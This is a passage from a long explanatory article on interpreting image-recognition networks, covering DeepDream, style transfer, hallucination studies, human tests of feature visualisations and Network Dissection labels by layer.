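The derivative for each unit is the unit's own activation. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels *x* is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = \sum_k a_k\, \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x}$$

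Each unit pulls the image towards the pattern it responds to, in proportion to its current activation, so a unit with zero activation has no effect. The notebook implements this in one line of code, which copies the layer's activations into its gradient. The notebook describes its target as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The gradient of that norm points in the same direction as the copied activations and differs only in length. The program rescales every step, so the picture is the same.

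### How a faint resemblance decides the result

Suppose a single number *x* describes a patch of cloud. When *x* is positive it excites a dog channel, whose activation is *x*. When *x* is negative it excites a bird channel, whose activation is −*x*. In both cases *E* is *x*²/2 and its gradient is *x*, so a step of size 0.1 multiplies *x* by 1.1:

| Starting value | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 30 steps |
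|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.67 | −1.74 |

Amplification turns a patch that looks very slightly like a dog into an obvious dog, and a patch that looks equally slightly like a bird into an obvious bird. The two starting values differ by only 0.2, perhaps too little for a person to notice in a cloud. The finished image therefore exaggerates how much the original looked like either animal.

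A real network behaves less neatly because the pixel pattern that excites a unit changes with the image, and pixels cannot go beyond black or white. The notebook also divides each step by the average size of the gradient, which keeps the average step size constant. If one patch has a resemblance of 0.1 and another −0.3, the average size is 0.2, and a rescaled step of 0.1 takes them to 0.15 and −0.45. Both grow by half in size, so the stronger resemblance remains the stronger one.

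TensorFlow's version maximises the average activation instead of the squared activations, so every active unit has equal weight in the gradient, however weakly it is active. In the single-patch example without rescaling, 30 steps of this version would take starting values of 0.1 and 0.2 to 3.1 and 3.2, whereas squaring takes them to 1.74 and 3.49. Averaging therefore nearly erases the two-to-one ratio between a strong resemblance and a weak one, which squaring preserves. In both versions, a faint resemblance still determines the direction in which the image changes, because a unit whose activation is zero after the ReLU step passes no gradient back.

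### Strokes, animals and buildings

Mordvintsev and colleagues found that the choice of layer determined how complex the added patterns were. Low layers tended to produce strokes and simple ornament, and high layers complex features or whole objects. In the DeepDream notebook's example of a lower layer, amplifying a step inside mixed3b makes the sky look like an impressionist painting.

Clouds turned into animals, some of them mixtures that the researchers labelled "Admiral Dog", "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". The starting picture influenced what appeared. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. This is because a horizon with a few vertical marks, for example, already activates tower-like features slightly, and the feedback amplifies them.

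To remove the influence of the starting picture, Mordvintsev and colleagues repeatedly zoomed in slightly on the output and fed it back into the program. The notebook does this 100 times, keeping the central 95% of the picture's width each time, so the hundredth frame has grown out of a strip of sky about 6 pixels wide. The same loop works from random noise. Some patterns come up more often than others, which the notebook compares to basins of attraction, states that a system tends to fall into from many starting points.

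Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the technique gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. They published selected pictures without counts or measurements, so their evidence supports only a qualitative judgement. An object can also appear in a picture even if the amplified layer has no feature for objects. The artist Gene Kogan, in *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), got shapes like chalices by enhancing an early step inside mixed3a. A unit there covers only 27 pixels, so it cannot respond to a shape that fills the picture. Kogan repeatedly zoomed into the output and switched between layers, so the large shapes may have begun as small curves that later rounds enlarged and joined.

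The eyes and buildings in images made by amplifying high layers reflect something the network learned, because a large receptive field allows a unit to detect objects but does not guarantee that it will.

### Why the animals are so often dogs

The best-known DeepDream creatures are the "puppy slugs", long bodies covered in dog faces. Mordvintsev and colleagues said the animals appeared because the network had learned mostly from images of animals. ImageNet's standard list doesn't quite fit that explanation, since only roughly 400 of its 1,000 classes are animals. But about 120 of those are dog breeds, far more classes than any comparable kind of object has.

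Training on many dog breeds probably gave the network many ear and snout channels, and this affects DeepDream because every channel adds its own square to the total. Suppose three channels all respond to the same dog-like pattern with strength *x*. The gradient is then 3*x* instead of *x*, and a step of 0.1 multiplies the pattern by 1.3. After ten steps the pattern has grown from 0.1 to 1.38, while one that also started at 0.1 but has only one channel has reached 0.26.

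Researchers at MIT had trained the InceptionV1 architecture on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran DeepDream on this network, starting from noise, the pictures filled with buildings. The algorithm and the architecture were the same, so the change of subject came from the training data. The frequency of dogs in DeepDream images therefore reflects ImageNet as much as how vision networks work. We also can't use that frequency to estimate what share of the ImageNet network's features concern dogs, because the feedback exaggerates small differences.

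### Guide images and style transfer

The notebook lets the user steer the result with a second picture, called the "guide". The program records the guide's activations in the chosen layer. For each position in the changing image, it finds the position in the guide whose activations match best, and uses those activations as the gradient in place of the image's own. With a photograph of flowers as the guide, the sky takes on flower-like detail. The network and its training are unchanged, so the subject of a DeepDream image depends on the target as well as on the training data.

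Two months after the Google post, Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge (2015) published *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, which combines the content of a photograph with the style of a painting. This technique, style transfer, minimises a distance to two targets instead of amplifying what is there:

$$L(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j,c} \big( a_{i,j,c}(x) - a_{i,j,c}(\text{photograph}) \big)^2 + \beta \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert G^{\ell}(x) - G^{\ell}(\text{painting}) \big\rVert^2$$

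The content term compares activations position by position in one layer, so it preserves where things are. The style term compares Gram matrices *G* from several layers *ℓ*. These matrices record which channels are active together but not where, so the style term keeps a painting's colours and brushwork but loses its layout. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms.

The choice of layer matters for both content and style. Gatys and colleagues took the content from the fourth of VGG's five blocks of layers, and in a 2016 follow-up paper they compared this with a layer from the second block. The earlier layer kept so much fine detail that the result looked like the photograph with a painted texture laid over it. With the later layer, the buildings in the photograph stayed in place while brushstrokes replaced their details. For style, the early layers carried over colours and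 small textures, and adding later layers carried over larger structures such as long swirls.

A search found an image that has brushstrokes in place of a photograph's detail but produces similar activations in a later layer. This is evidence of abstraction in the sense of invariance, because the layer's activations stay nearly the same under at least this change. DeepDream cannot provide such evidence because it only amplifies what a layer detects and does not test which changes leave the activations nearly the same.

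### Showing DeepDream images to people

DeepDream's pictures reminded many people of psychedelic hallucinations. Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) tested the resemblance in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*. They filmed a university campus with a panoramic camera, applied DeepDream to each frame, and showed the result in a virtual-reality headset. They amplified a step inside mixed4d and carried some of the added patterns from each frame to the next so that the creatures in the video didn't flicker.

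In the first experiment, 12 people watched the altered video and the original, and answered a questionnaire about altered states after each. Their ratings differed on ten questions, including patterns, strangeness and the sense of space. Seven of these differences remained significant under a conventional test that corrected for the number of questions. Clara Rastelli and colleagues found a similar increase in altered-state ratings among 52 people in *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility* (2022).

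Suzuki and colleagues also compared their ratings with those of 15 people who had taken psilocybin in an earlier study. They found clear evidence of a difference only for intensity and called the experiences broadly similar. But the evidence for similarity is weak, because the two groups were too small to settle most of the other questions. The control video was unaltered, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dog faces from that of heavy distortion in general.

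In the second experiment, 22 people tried to hold down a button for one, two or four seconds while watching. Psychedelic drugs can distort the sense of time, but the altered video did not change how long people held the button.

All the viewers saw images from one high layer. The 2017 paper also includes images from lower layers, which show geometric patterns and parts of objects, but no viewer rated them. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether changing the layer changes what people experience.

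### Layers as a model of different hallucinations

In *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024) made the target layer one of three settings. They amplified CaffeNet's last layer, fc8, when they wanted objects to appear, and its fourth, conv4, when they wanted simple patterns. They also switched on Nguyen and colleagues' image generator when they wanted realistic images. The third setting determined whether the program amplified one unit chosen in advance or, as in DeepDream, every active unit.

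They matched these settings to descriptions of hallucinations in three groups: people with Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia, people with Charles Bonnet syndrome (hallucinations that follow a loss of sight), and people who had taken psychedelics. The last column gives the Inception Score, an automatic measure of realism, for sets of 32 images:

| Hallucination modelled | Generator | Layer | Units amplified | Score |
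|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's or Lewy body, complex | On | fc8 | One, chosen in advance | 19.92 |
| Charles Bonnet, complex | On | fc8 | One, chosen in advance | 22.40 |
| Charles Bonnet, simple | On | conv4 | One, chosen in advance | 6.68 |
| Psychedelic, complex | Off | fc8 | All active units | 5.52 |
| Psychedelic, simple | Off | conv4 | All active units | 3.42 |
| Unaltered pictures | – | – | – | 28.54 |

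With the generator off, amplifying fc8 turned mushrooms and flowers into fish-like and bird-like forms that still followed the original outlines. Amplifying conv4 produced geometric shapes and kaleidoscopic patterns. The scores should be treated with some caution, because an image scores well when a classifier confidently assigns it to a single category. This favours images made to excite one category unit, whether or not they look real.

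Suzuki and colleagues then asked people which images resembled their own hallucinations. Of the 22 patients they interviewed, 17 could do the task, and all of them chose only images made with the generator. But for complex hallucinations, most picked the original photograph or an image from an early step of the search, before much had changed. In an online survey, people who had recently taken psychedelics chose between three images made with the generator and three made without it, and preferred those made without it by a wide margin. The analysis included 77 people, well short of the planned 200.

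These results support the effect of the generator but provide little evidence about layers. The survey showed complex and simple images in separate blocks, so respondents never chose between a high layer and a low one. It also didn't test DeepDream's amplification of a whole layer for complex hallucinations, since the analysis of those images lists only versions that amplified a single unit. The survey gave mixed support to the assumption that psychedelic hallucinations develop from the visible scene. On a scale from 1 (completely dependent on the scene) to 5 (completely independent), respondents rated their simple hallucinations at 2.3 on average and their complex ones at 3.16.

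The model that matches low layers to geometric hallucinations and high layers to hallucinated objects is thus plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. In *Beyond the reducing valve*, Suzuki (2026) makes a narrower argument about the networks themselves: DeepDream images expose features that help a network classify, and these need not form an accurate internal copy of the world. He proposes new experiments to test the further hypothesis that psychedelics expose similar features in the human brain.

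### What the hybrid creatures show

The hybrids fit Suzuki's narrower reading. A dog's face in the middle of a fish shows that the layer can detect dog features locally, without the rest of a dog around them. An image can contain several such features in combinations that no training photograph showed.

A small change to the cloud example shows how a hybrid forms. In that example, dog and bird were opposites, so only one could grow. Suppose instead that a patch has two independent numbers, one that excites a dog channel and one that excites a fish channel, and both start at 0.1. After 30 steps, both have reached 1.74, and the patch is strongly dog-like and strongly fish-like. The target is a sum over units, with no term that penalises combining a dog and a fish in one body, so we should expect hybrids even if the network never confuses dogs with fish in photographs.

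The hybrids don't show that the network represents whole scenes, because a dog's head in the sky can add as much to the sum of squares as one on a lawn. The program also runs the network only up to the chosen layer. When it amplifies mixed4c, it never computes the later layers or the class scores, so anything they might represent about the whole picture can't affect the result.

The names "dream" and "imagination" are misleading. InceptionV1 does not produce pictures on its own. A separate program changes the pixels, and a person chooses the layer, step size and starting image. The program can produce a new animal such as a pig-snail by amplifying pig features and snail features together, without a plan for that animal.

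## Tests of whether the images show how a network works

If an optimised image shows what a channel responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the channel responds to new photographs. Several groups of researchers have tested this by asking participants to make such predictions, which can be marked right or wrong, rather than to judge whether an image looks meaningful.

### Predicting which photograph excites a channel

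Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on a network's intermediate layers, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They tested InceptionV1, using synthetic images made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In each trial, the participant saw nine images that strongly excited one channel and nine that excited it as little as possible. These reference images were either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's range of activations and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one from the top, which a guess would get right 50% of the time.

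The ten people in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images and in 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. If people either know the answer or guess, and half of their guesses are right, then they knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and in 84% with photographs. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

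A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number and kind of reference images:

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest image only | 65% | 73% |

Experts on neural networks did no better than newcomers. Channels the researchers had picked because their images looked clear were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This eases the worry that published examples are much more informative than the rest.

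Photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage because the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied, reasonably, that these methods are meant to explain how networks respond to natural images. But the task has another weakness. If all nine reference photographs show dogs on grass, a participant can pick the new photograph of a dog on grass without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass.

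### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had claimed an advantage for optimised images in exactly this situation. Photographs that excite a channel may contain things that merely occur together, such as a dog's eye and the rest of its face. Optimisation should produce only what causes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

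Researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square over a different place. At InceptionV1's input size, the square hides about a sixth of the picture. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more.

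The study involved 323 online participants, and the main comparison used five groups of 50. People who saw synthetic reference images were right about 67% of the time. Three other groups, who saw either photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, scored 66% to 67%. The group with no reference images scored 60%.

People can reach 60% because the covered photographs contain clues. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible is right 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose square hides the area with less contrast. With the synthetic images, people did only about seven percentage points better than without them, and about four points better than either simple rule. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the small gain, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to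 6 points better than the online participants.

The synthetic images did help, since the difference from 60% was statistically significant, but the experiment showed no sign that they isolate causes better than photographs do. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed square is imprecise, because it may hide an eye together with half an ear. Results also varied widely between channels. People found the task easy for one channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored near chance on others.

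*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar test with 174 people and three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The test compared four conditions, including the 2017 method and a control with no visualisation. Both the visualisation condition and the network affected how often people were right, so the 2021 percentages may not hold for other methods and networks.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

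Networks have grown much larger since InceptionV1, and there was reason to hope that this would make them easier to interpret, because a larger network might have enough units to give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They repeated the task with two photographs for 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

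With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network. They helped noticeably more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but still far less than photographs did.

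In most of the networks, a layer's depth did not predict how well people could interpret its units, although the usual picture of increasingly abstract layers might suggest that it would. The exceptions were two networks trained on captioned images, whose later layers were easier to interpret than their early ones.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captions. They kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's range, beginning with the 99th percentile. A photograph at that point still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, yet accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with photographic references. The references had helped people recognise what activates a unit most, but had taught them little about the rest of its behaviour.

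In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (May 2026) found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly exciting reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it prefers. If 50% were the right baseline, participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The weakest images were still on the screen, so participants could find the answer by rejecting whichever new photograph looked more like those.

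This changes comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50 only about 23. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images still holds. Borowski and colleagues found it even when participants saw only one strongly exciting image and so had no weak images to use for elimination.

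Colin and colleagues designed a different task to avoid the problem. They studied sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that excited the feature, and maps of where in those photographs it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A score of 50 means they chose a place with average activation. In a separate task, they described features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

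| Network | Trained on | Location score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features they located least accurately, so confidence is poor evidence of understanding. The four general-purpose networks all scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of similar size. The older finding that progress does not make networks easier to interpret therefore also holds for this task, and for features as well as units. We can't tell from the scores how much the synthetic images contributed, because every participant also had the photographs and maps.

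### Following synthetic images through the layers

These experiments depend on what people notice. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) instead compared how synthetic and natural images activate the network, without human participants.

They began with the class units in InceptionV1's last layer, because it is clear what those units are supposed to detect. For each class they made an image with the 2017 method. If the image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should produce activations in the earlier layers similar to those produced by cat photographs. They measured how similar two sets of activations were with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the same units are the most active in both.

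To interpret the correlations they needed two reference points. Two photographs of the same class show how much similarity we can hope for, and photographs of different classes show how much arises between unrelated images. The score for a layer places the synthetic image between the two:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Suppose that, in some layer, photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.5 and photographs of different classes have a correlation of 0.3. If a synthetic image has a correlation of 0.32 with photographs of its class, the score is (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1, so the synthetic image is barely closer to its class than a photograph of a different class would be.

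Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the average score was about 0. In many of those layers, cat photographs produced activations as similar to those from pizza photographs as to those from the synthetic cat. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that a useful image might differ from photographs in fine detail and so activate the earliest layers differently. But they expected a match in the middle layers, where researchers had reported textures and parts of objects. They concluded that the synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

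Their conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The correlation covers all the activations in a layer, including those for backgrounds that photographs of a class often share. If many cat photographs include a sofa, for example, a synthetic cat without one would score lower even if its ears and fur activated the right units. The low scores show that the synthetic image as a whole is a very unusual input, but they don't show which of its features are misleading. The rise near the end is weak evidence in the images' favour, since the search was designed to excite a unit that reads directly from those layers. The check also used class images from one network, so it didn't test images made for channels in the middle of the network.

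Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images misleading while barely changing how it processes photographs.

### When a maximum tells us about other images

Better optimisation cannot remove every problem, because we usually can't infer much about a function's other values from where it is highest. Geirhos and colleagues made this precise by asking how well we can predict a unit's activation for any other image if we know exactly which images excite it most and least, and the activation for each.

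If we see only the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, we can predict its activation for another image by guessing halfway between the two values. This guess can't be wrong by more than half the range. There is a proof that, if the function that computes the activation is unknown, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. This remains true even if we know that the function is a neural network trained in the standard way. There is also no guaranteed way to tell whether the activation for another image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

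Even a unit that computes a simple weighted sum can defeat us. Take two units that look at two pixels, each of which can have any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Unit A computes 6*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 2, and unit B computes *x*₁ − 6*x*₂ + 3:

| First pixel | Second pixel | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black | 4 | 4 |
| Black | White | −3 | −3 |
| Black | Black | −2 | 3 |
| White | White | 3 | −2 |

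Units A and B have the same best and worst images, and each of these images activates both units equally. Perfect visualisations of the two units would therefore be identical. But a black image produces an activation near the minimum in unit A and near the maximum in unit B.

The two images are enough to predict a unit's response to other images only under much stronger assumptions. If a unit computes a weighted sum of a single input, its graph is a straight line, and the two ends determine every point between them. If we know that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, we can at least tell whether another image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the activation always rises with each input is not enough. The earlier unit with weights (4, −3) was easy to interpret only because we knew that it computed a weighted sum and had fixed the length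 of the image.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it covers the worst case that fits its assumptions. It does not establish how often units in trained networks behave that badly, and people's success with the most extreme photographs suggests that many do not. The argument also applies to photographs, since the strongest and weakest in a collection again show a unit's activation at only two points. The case for preferring photographs therefore depends on the human experiments, not on this theorem.

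### A brain model and the difference between an extreme and normal function

An optimised image shows something that raises the chosen activation to an extreme. A unit's normal function is how it responds to the images the network ordinarily receives, and what later layers do with those responses. The two can differ, as a recent study of a model of the brain clearly shows.

TRIBE v2 predicts the activity that a brain scanner would record while someone watches a video. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (May 2026), Bladon and Bent used it to make images for seven regions of the visual cortex. For each region, they searched for an image that raised the average predicted response there, with a penalty on the average response elsewhere. They ran the search five times per region from different random starts.

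The images broadly matched what neuroscientists know about these regions. Those for V1, an early visual area, contained small edges, and those for V4, a later one, contained larger curves. Images for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, contained shapes like eyes, noses and jaws. The researchers replaced one of the five face images in the published grid with the clearest face they had produced, so the grid makes the method look slightly better than it is.

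The best greyscale image for the face area raised its predicted response to 0.339, while a portrait photograph raised it to 0.080, about a quarter as much. Bladon and Bent concluded that the search had found "adversarial super-stimuli", not typical examples of a face. A colour version reached 0.343, which they attributed partly to fine texture laid over the face. The facial features in these images are good evidence that the model associates the region with faces. But the strength of the response doesn't show how strongly the region would respond to an ordinary face, since the portrait's predicted response was much lower. The comparison used only one photograph, so another might do as well as the generated images. All the figures are the model's predictions, since nobody showed the images to people in a scanner.

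The images for area MT show how an image that maximises activation can mislead. In real brains, MT responds mainly to movement, but the search could change only a still picture, so it produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Bladon and Bent recognised the streaks as motion because they already knew what MT does. Someone without that knowledge might well have concluded that the region detects diagonal lines.

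### Better images, natural examples and hypotheses

Supporters of feature visualisation can reply that the human experiments mostly tested a method from 2017, and that methods with better constraints might do better. Görgün and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested VITAL, a newer method, with 58 people. Participants rated how well images of a class matched its name, rated how well images for units inside the network matched photographs that strongly activated those units, and described images in their own words. VITAL did better than the older methods on all three tasks. For the third, a language model was used to measure how similar each description was to the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than any other method's.

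These tasks measure whether people recognise an image, which is easier than predicting what a unit will do. VITAL also has an advantage when its images are compared with photographs, because its search copies the statistics of photographs that excite the unit. To answer the earlier experiments directly, researchers would need to show that people who see VITAL's images can predict the unit's activations for new photographs, including less extreme ones. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues also means that better constraints cannot make a single maximum describe a whole function. It does not apply in the same way to VITAL or to the 2026 method that samples a distribution of images, because neither relies on a single maximum.

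In the 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from pairing synthetic images with photographs, another common recommendation. People who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than those who saw only photographs or only synthetic images. The reason for pairing them is that photographs show the kind of input the unit receives in practice, and the synthetic image may suggest which part of them matters. Pairing may still help a researcher who can test particular ideas, which the participants could not do.

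Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images for exploration rather than confirmation. For unit 143 in mixed4a, for example, optimised images suggested that the unit responds to fur, and photographs then supported the guess. Exploration only requires the images to suggest good guesses more often than chance, and the evidence supports this.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about 25,000 US dollars. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the participants with a program that chooses between the two new images and counts how often it is right. The program uses photographs as references because synthetic images had worked less well with people. Colin and colleagues describe a 2024 method that also replaces the participants, using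 an automatic measure of visual similarity, and agrees reasonably well with human judgements. Such programs can find units that people would probably find easy to interpret, but they have the same flaws as the task they imitate.

Suppose the optimised image for a unit shows a dog's snout. From the image alone, we can conclude only that this picture strongly excites the unit, given the constraints of the search that produced it. A reasonable first guess is that the unit detects snouts, but the fur around the snout might cause the activation instead, and the unit might also respond to other things. Photographs can test both possibilities. Testing whether the network uses the unit to recognise dogs requires changing the unit's activation and observing the effect on the output.

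## What each layer responds to and what it discards

The images of InceptionV1 in *Feature Visualization* progress from edges through textures, patterns and parts to objects. DeepDream pictures suggest a similar order. But one optimised image can't establish what a unit responds to, so the order needs other evidence. Researchers can use labelled photographs to test what each layer responds to, and reconstruct pictures from a layer's activations to see what it has discarded.

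### From edges to heads in InceptionV1

Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 channels in the network's first five layers into families. They looked at optimised images, photographs, and the weights connecting each channel to its neighbours.

| Layer | Channels | Common or notable detectors |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at one angle, contrasts between two colours |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges at one angle, whichever side is dark |
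| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | Boundaries of objects, spirals, S-shapes, parted fur, very small heads |

The edge detectors in the first layer are Gabor filters, which respond to a small patch of light and dark bands at a particular angle. According to *Distill*, an article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up 85% of that layer.

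Invariance appears as early as the second layer, where many channels respond to an edge even if it moves slightly or its light and dark sides swap. A network can therefore begin to discard irrelevant variation well before the layers that have features for objects.

Some feature families are less predictable than edges and curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes channels in mixed3a that respond where fine detail on one side gives way to coarse detail on the other, as when a furry animal stands in front of a blurred background. Boundary detectors in mixed3b combine this cue with edges and changes in colour, and respond to the change largely regardless of its direction.

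From mixed4a onwards, the named units become more varied. In mixed4a, unit 97 responds to several kinds of curve, while unit 143 responds to fur. Unit 9 in mixed5a responds to different kinds of ball, which look quite different from one another, so it has some of the generality that an abstract feature should have. Other late units are harder to place in the sequence. For example, unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars.

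The layers overlap considerably in what they detect. Mixed3b has head detectors alongside many simple colour detectors and channels that respond to some animal parts along with much else. Olah and colleagues called their families of channels ad hoc and suspected that only some were real groupings. They had studied a few channels in great detail and many others for only a few minutes. In 2020 the researchers studying InceptionV1 thought they understood about 80% of its early channels but only about 30% across the network, so the account of the later layers rests on a smaller share of the units.

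Sorting single channels can also miss features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors, which fill gaps between the angles that single channels cover. The paper also warns anyone repeating this work that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, which changed the network's behaviour significantly.

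### Matching units to labelled regions

Researchers who expect early layers to detect edges and late layers to detect objects may name units to match. To reduce this risk, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions where each unit activated with regions that people had already labelled. The images came from Broden, a dataset that the researchers built by combining several existing collections. It has labels for 1,197 concepts across colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

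The method treats all the units of a channel together and works as follows:

1. Run the network on every image and record the channel's activation at each position.
2. Find the value that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the regions above that value.
4. Measure how well these regions match the labelled regions for each concept, and give the channel the name of the best match.

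The measure in step 4 is called intersection over union. If *M* is the set of pixels marked for the channel and *L* is the set labelled with the concept, across all the relevant images, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Suppose the channel's regions contain 1,000 pixels, the regions labelled "dog" contain 3,000, and 600 pixels belong to both. The union contains 3,400 pixels, so the score is 600 / 3,400, or about 0.18. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04.

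That threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share just 8% of their pixels. One reason to set it low is that the score is limited when a channel's regions are much smaller than the concept's. If the channel's regions cover 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 10%, the score can't exceed 0.05 even when every marked pixel belongs to the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked.

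They applied the method to AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers, and found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers and more parts and objects in the fifth. The longer paper by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, gives counts that don't depend on the automatic labels. People looked at the image patches that most excited each channel of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and described what the patches had in common. Other people checked the descriptions. The table counts the channels whose descriptions passed:

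| Kind of description | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Total, out of all channels | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colours fall from 63% of the described channels in the first layer to 6% in the fifth, while objects rise from 4% to 59%, which supports the broad order. But parts don't dominate any layer, and textures are still common in the fourth. The mixture shifts gradually, and most kinds of feature appear in most layers.

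Some channels labelled as object detectors could also be responding only to colour or texture. In MIT CSAIL's list of automatic labels for the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one channel is labelled as a detector for the object "sky". Its receptive field is 11 pixels wide, so it can't recognise the sky as such and probably responds to smooth blue areas. MIT CSAIL's list for the third layer of an AlexNet starts with nine channels for grass and seven for trees. Broden classes both concepts as objects, but a good texture detector could match either. MIT CSAIL's list for a fifth layer again starts with trees and grass, but it includes a car detector with a score of 0.19, which is harder to explain by texture alone.

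Automatic labels can also be misleading in the early layers of InceptionV1. The automatic method matched channel 372 in mixed3b most closely with cats, but the channel appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Human reviewers accepted 37% of the automatic labels for AlexNet's first layer and 71% for its fifth, so the labels were less reliable for the first layer's simpler features.

A channel can match its label and still be a poor detector. Researchers measured hits and false alarms for supposed object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and found that these channels missed many examples of their object or responded to many other things. The names in these tables therefore describe only what a channel tends to respond to most strongly.

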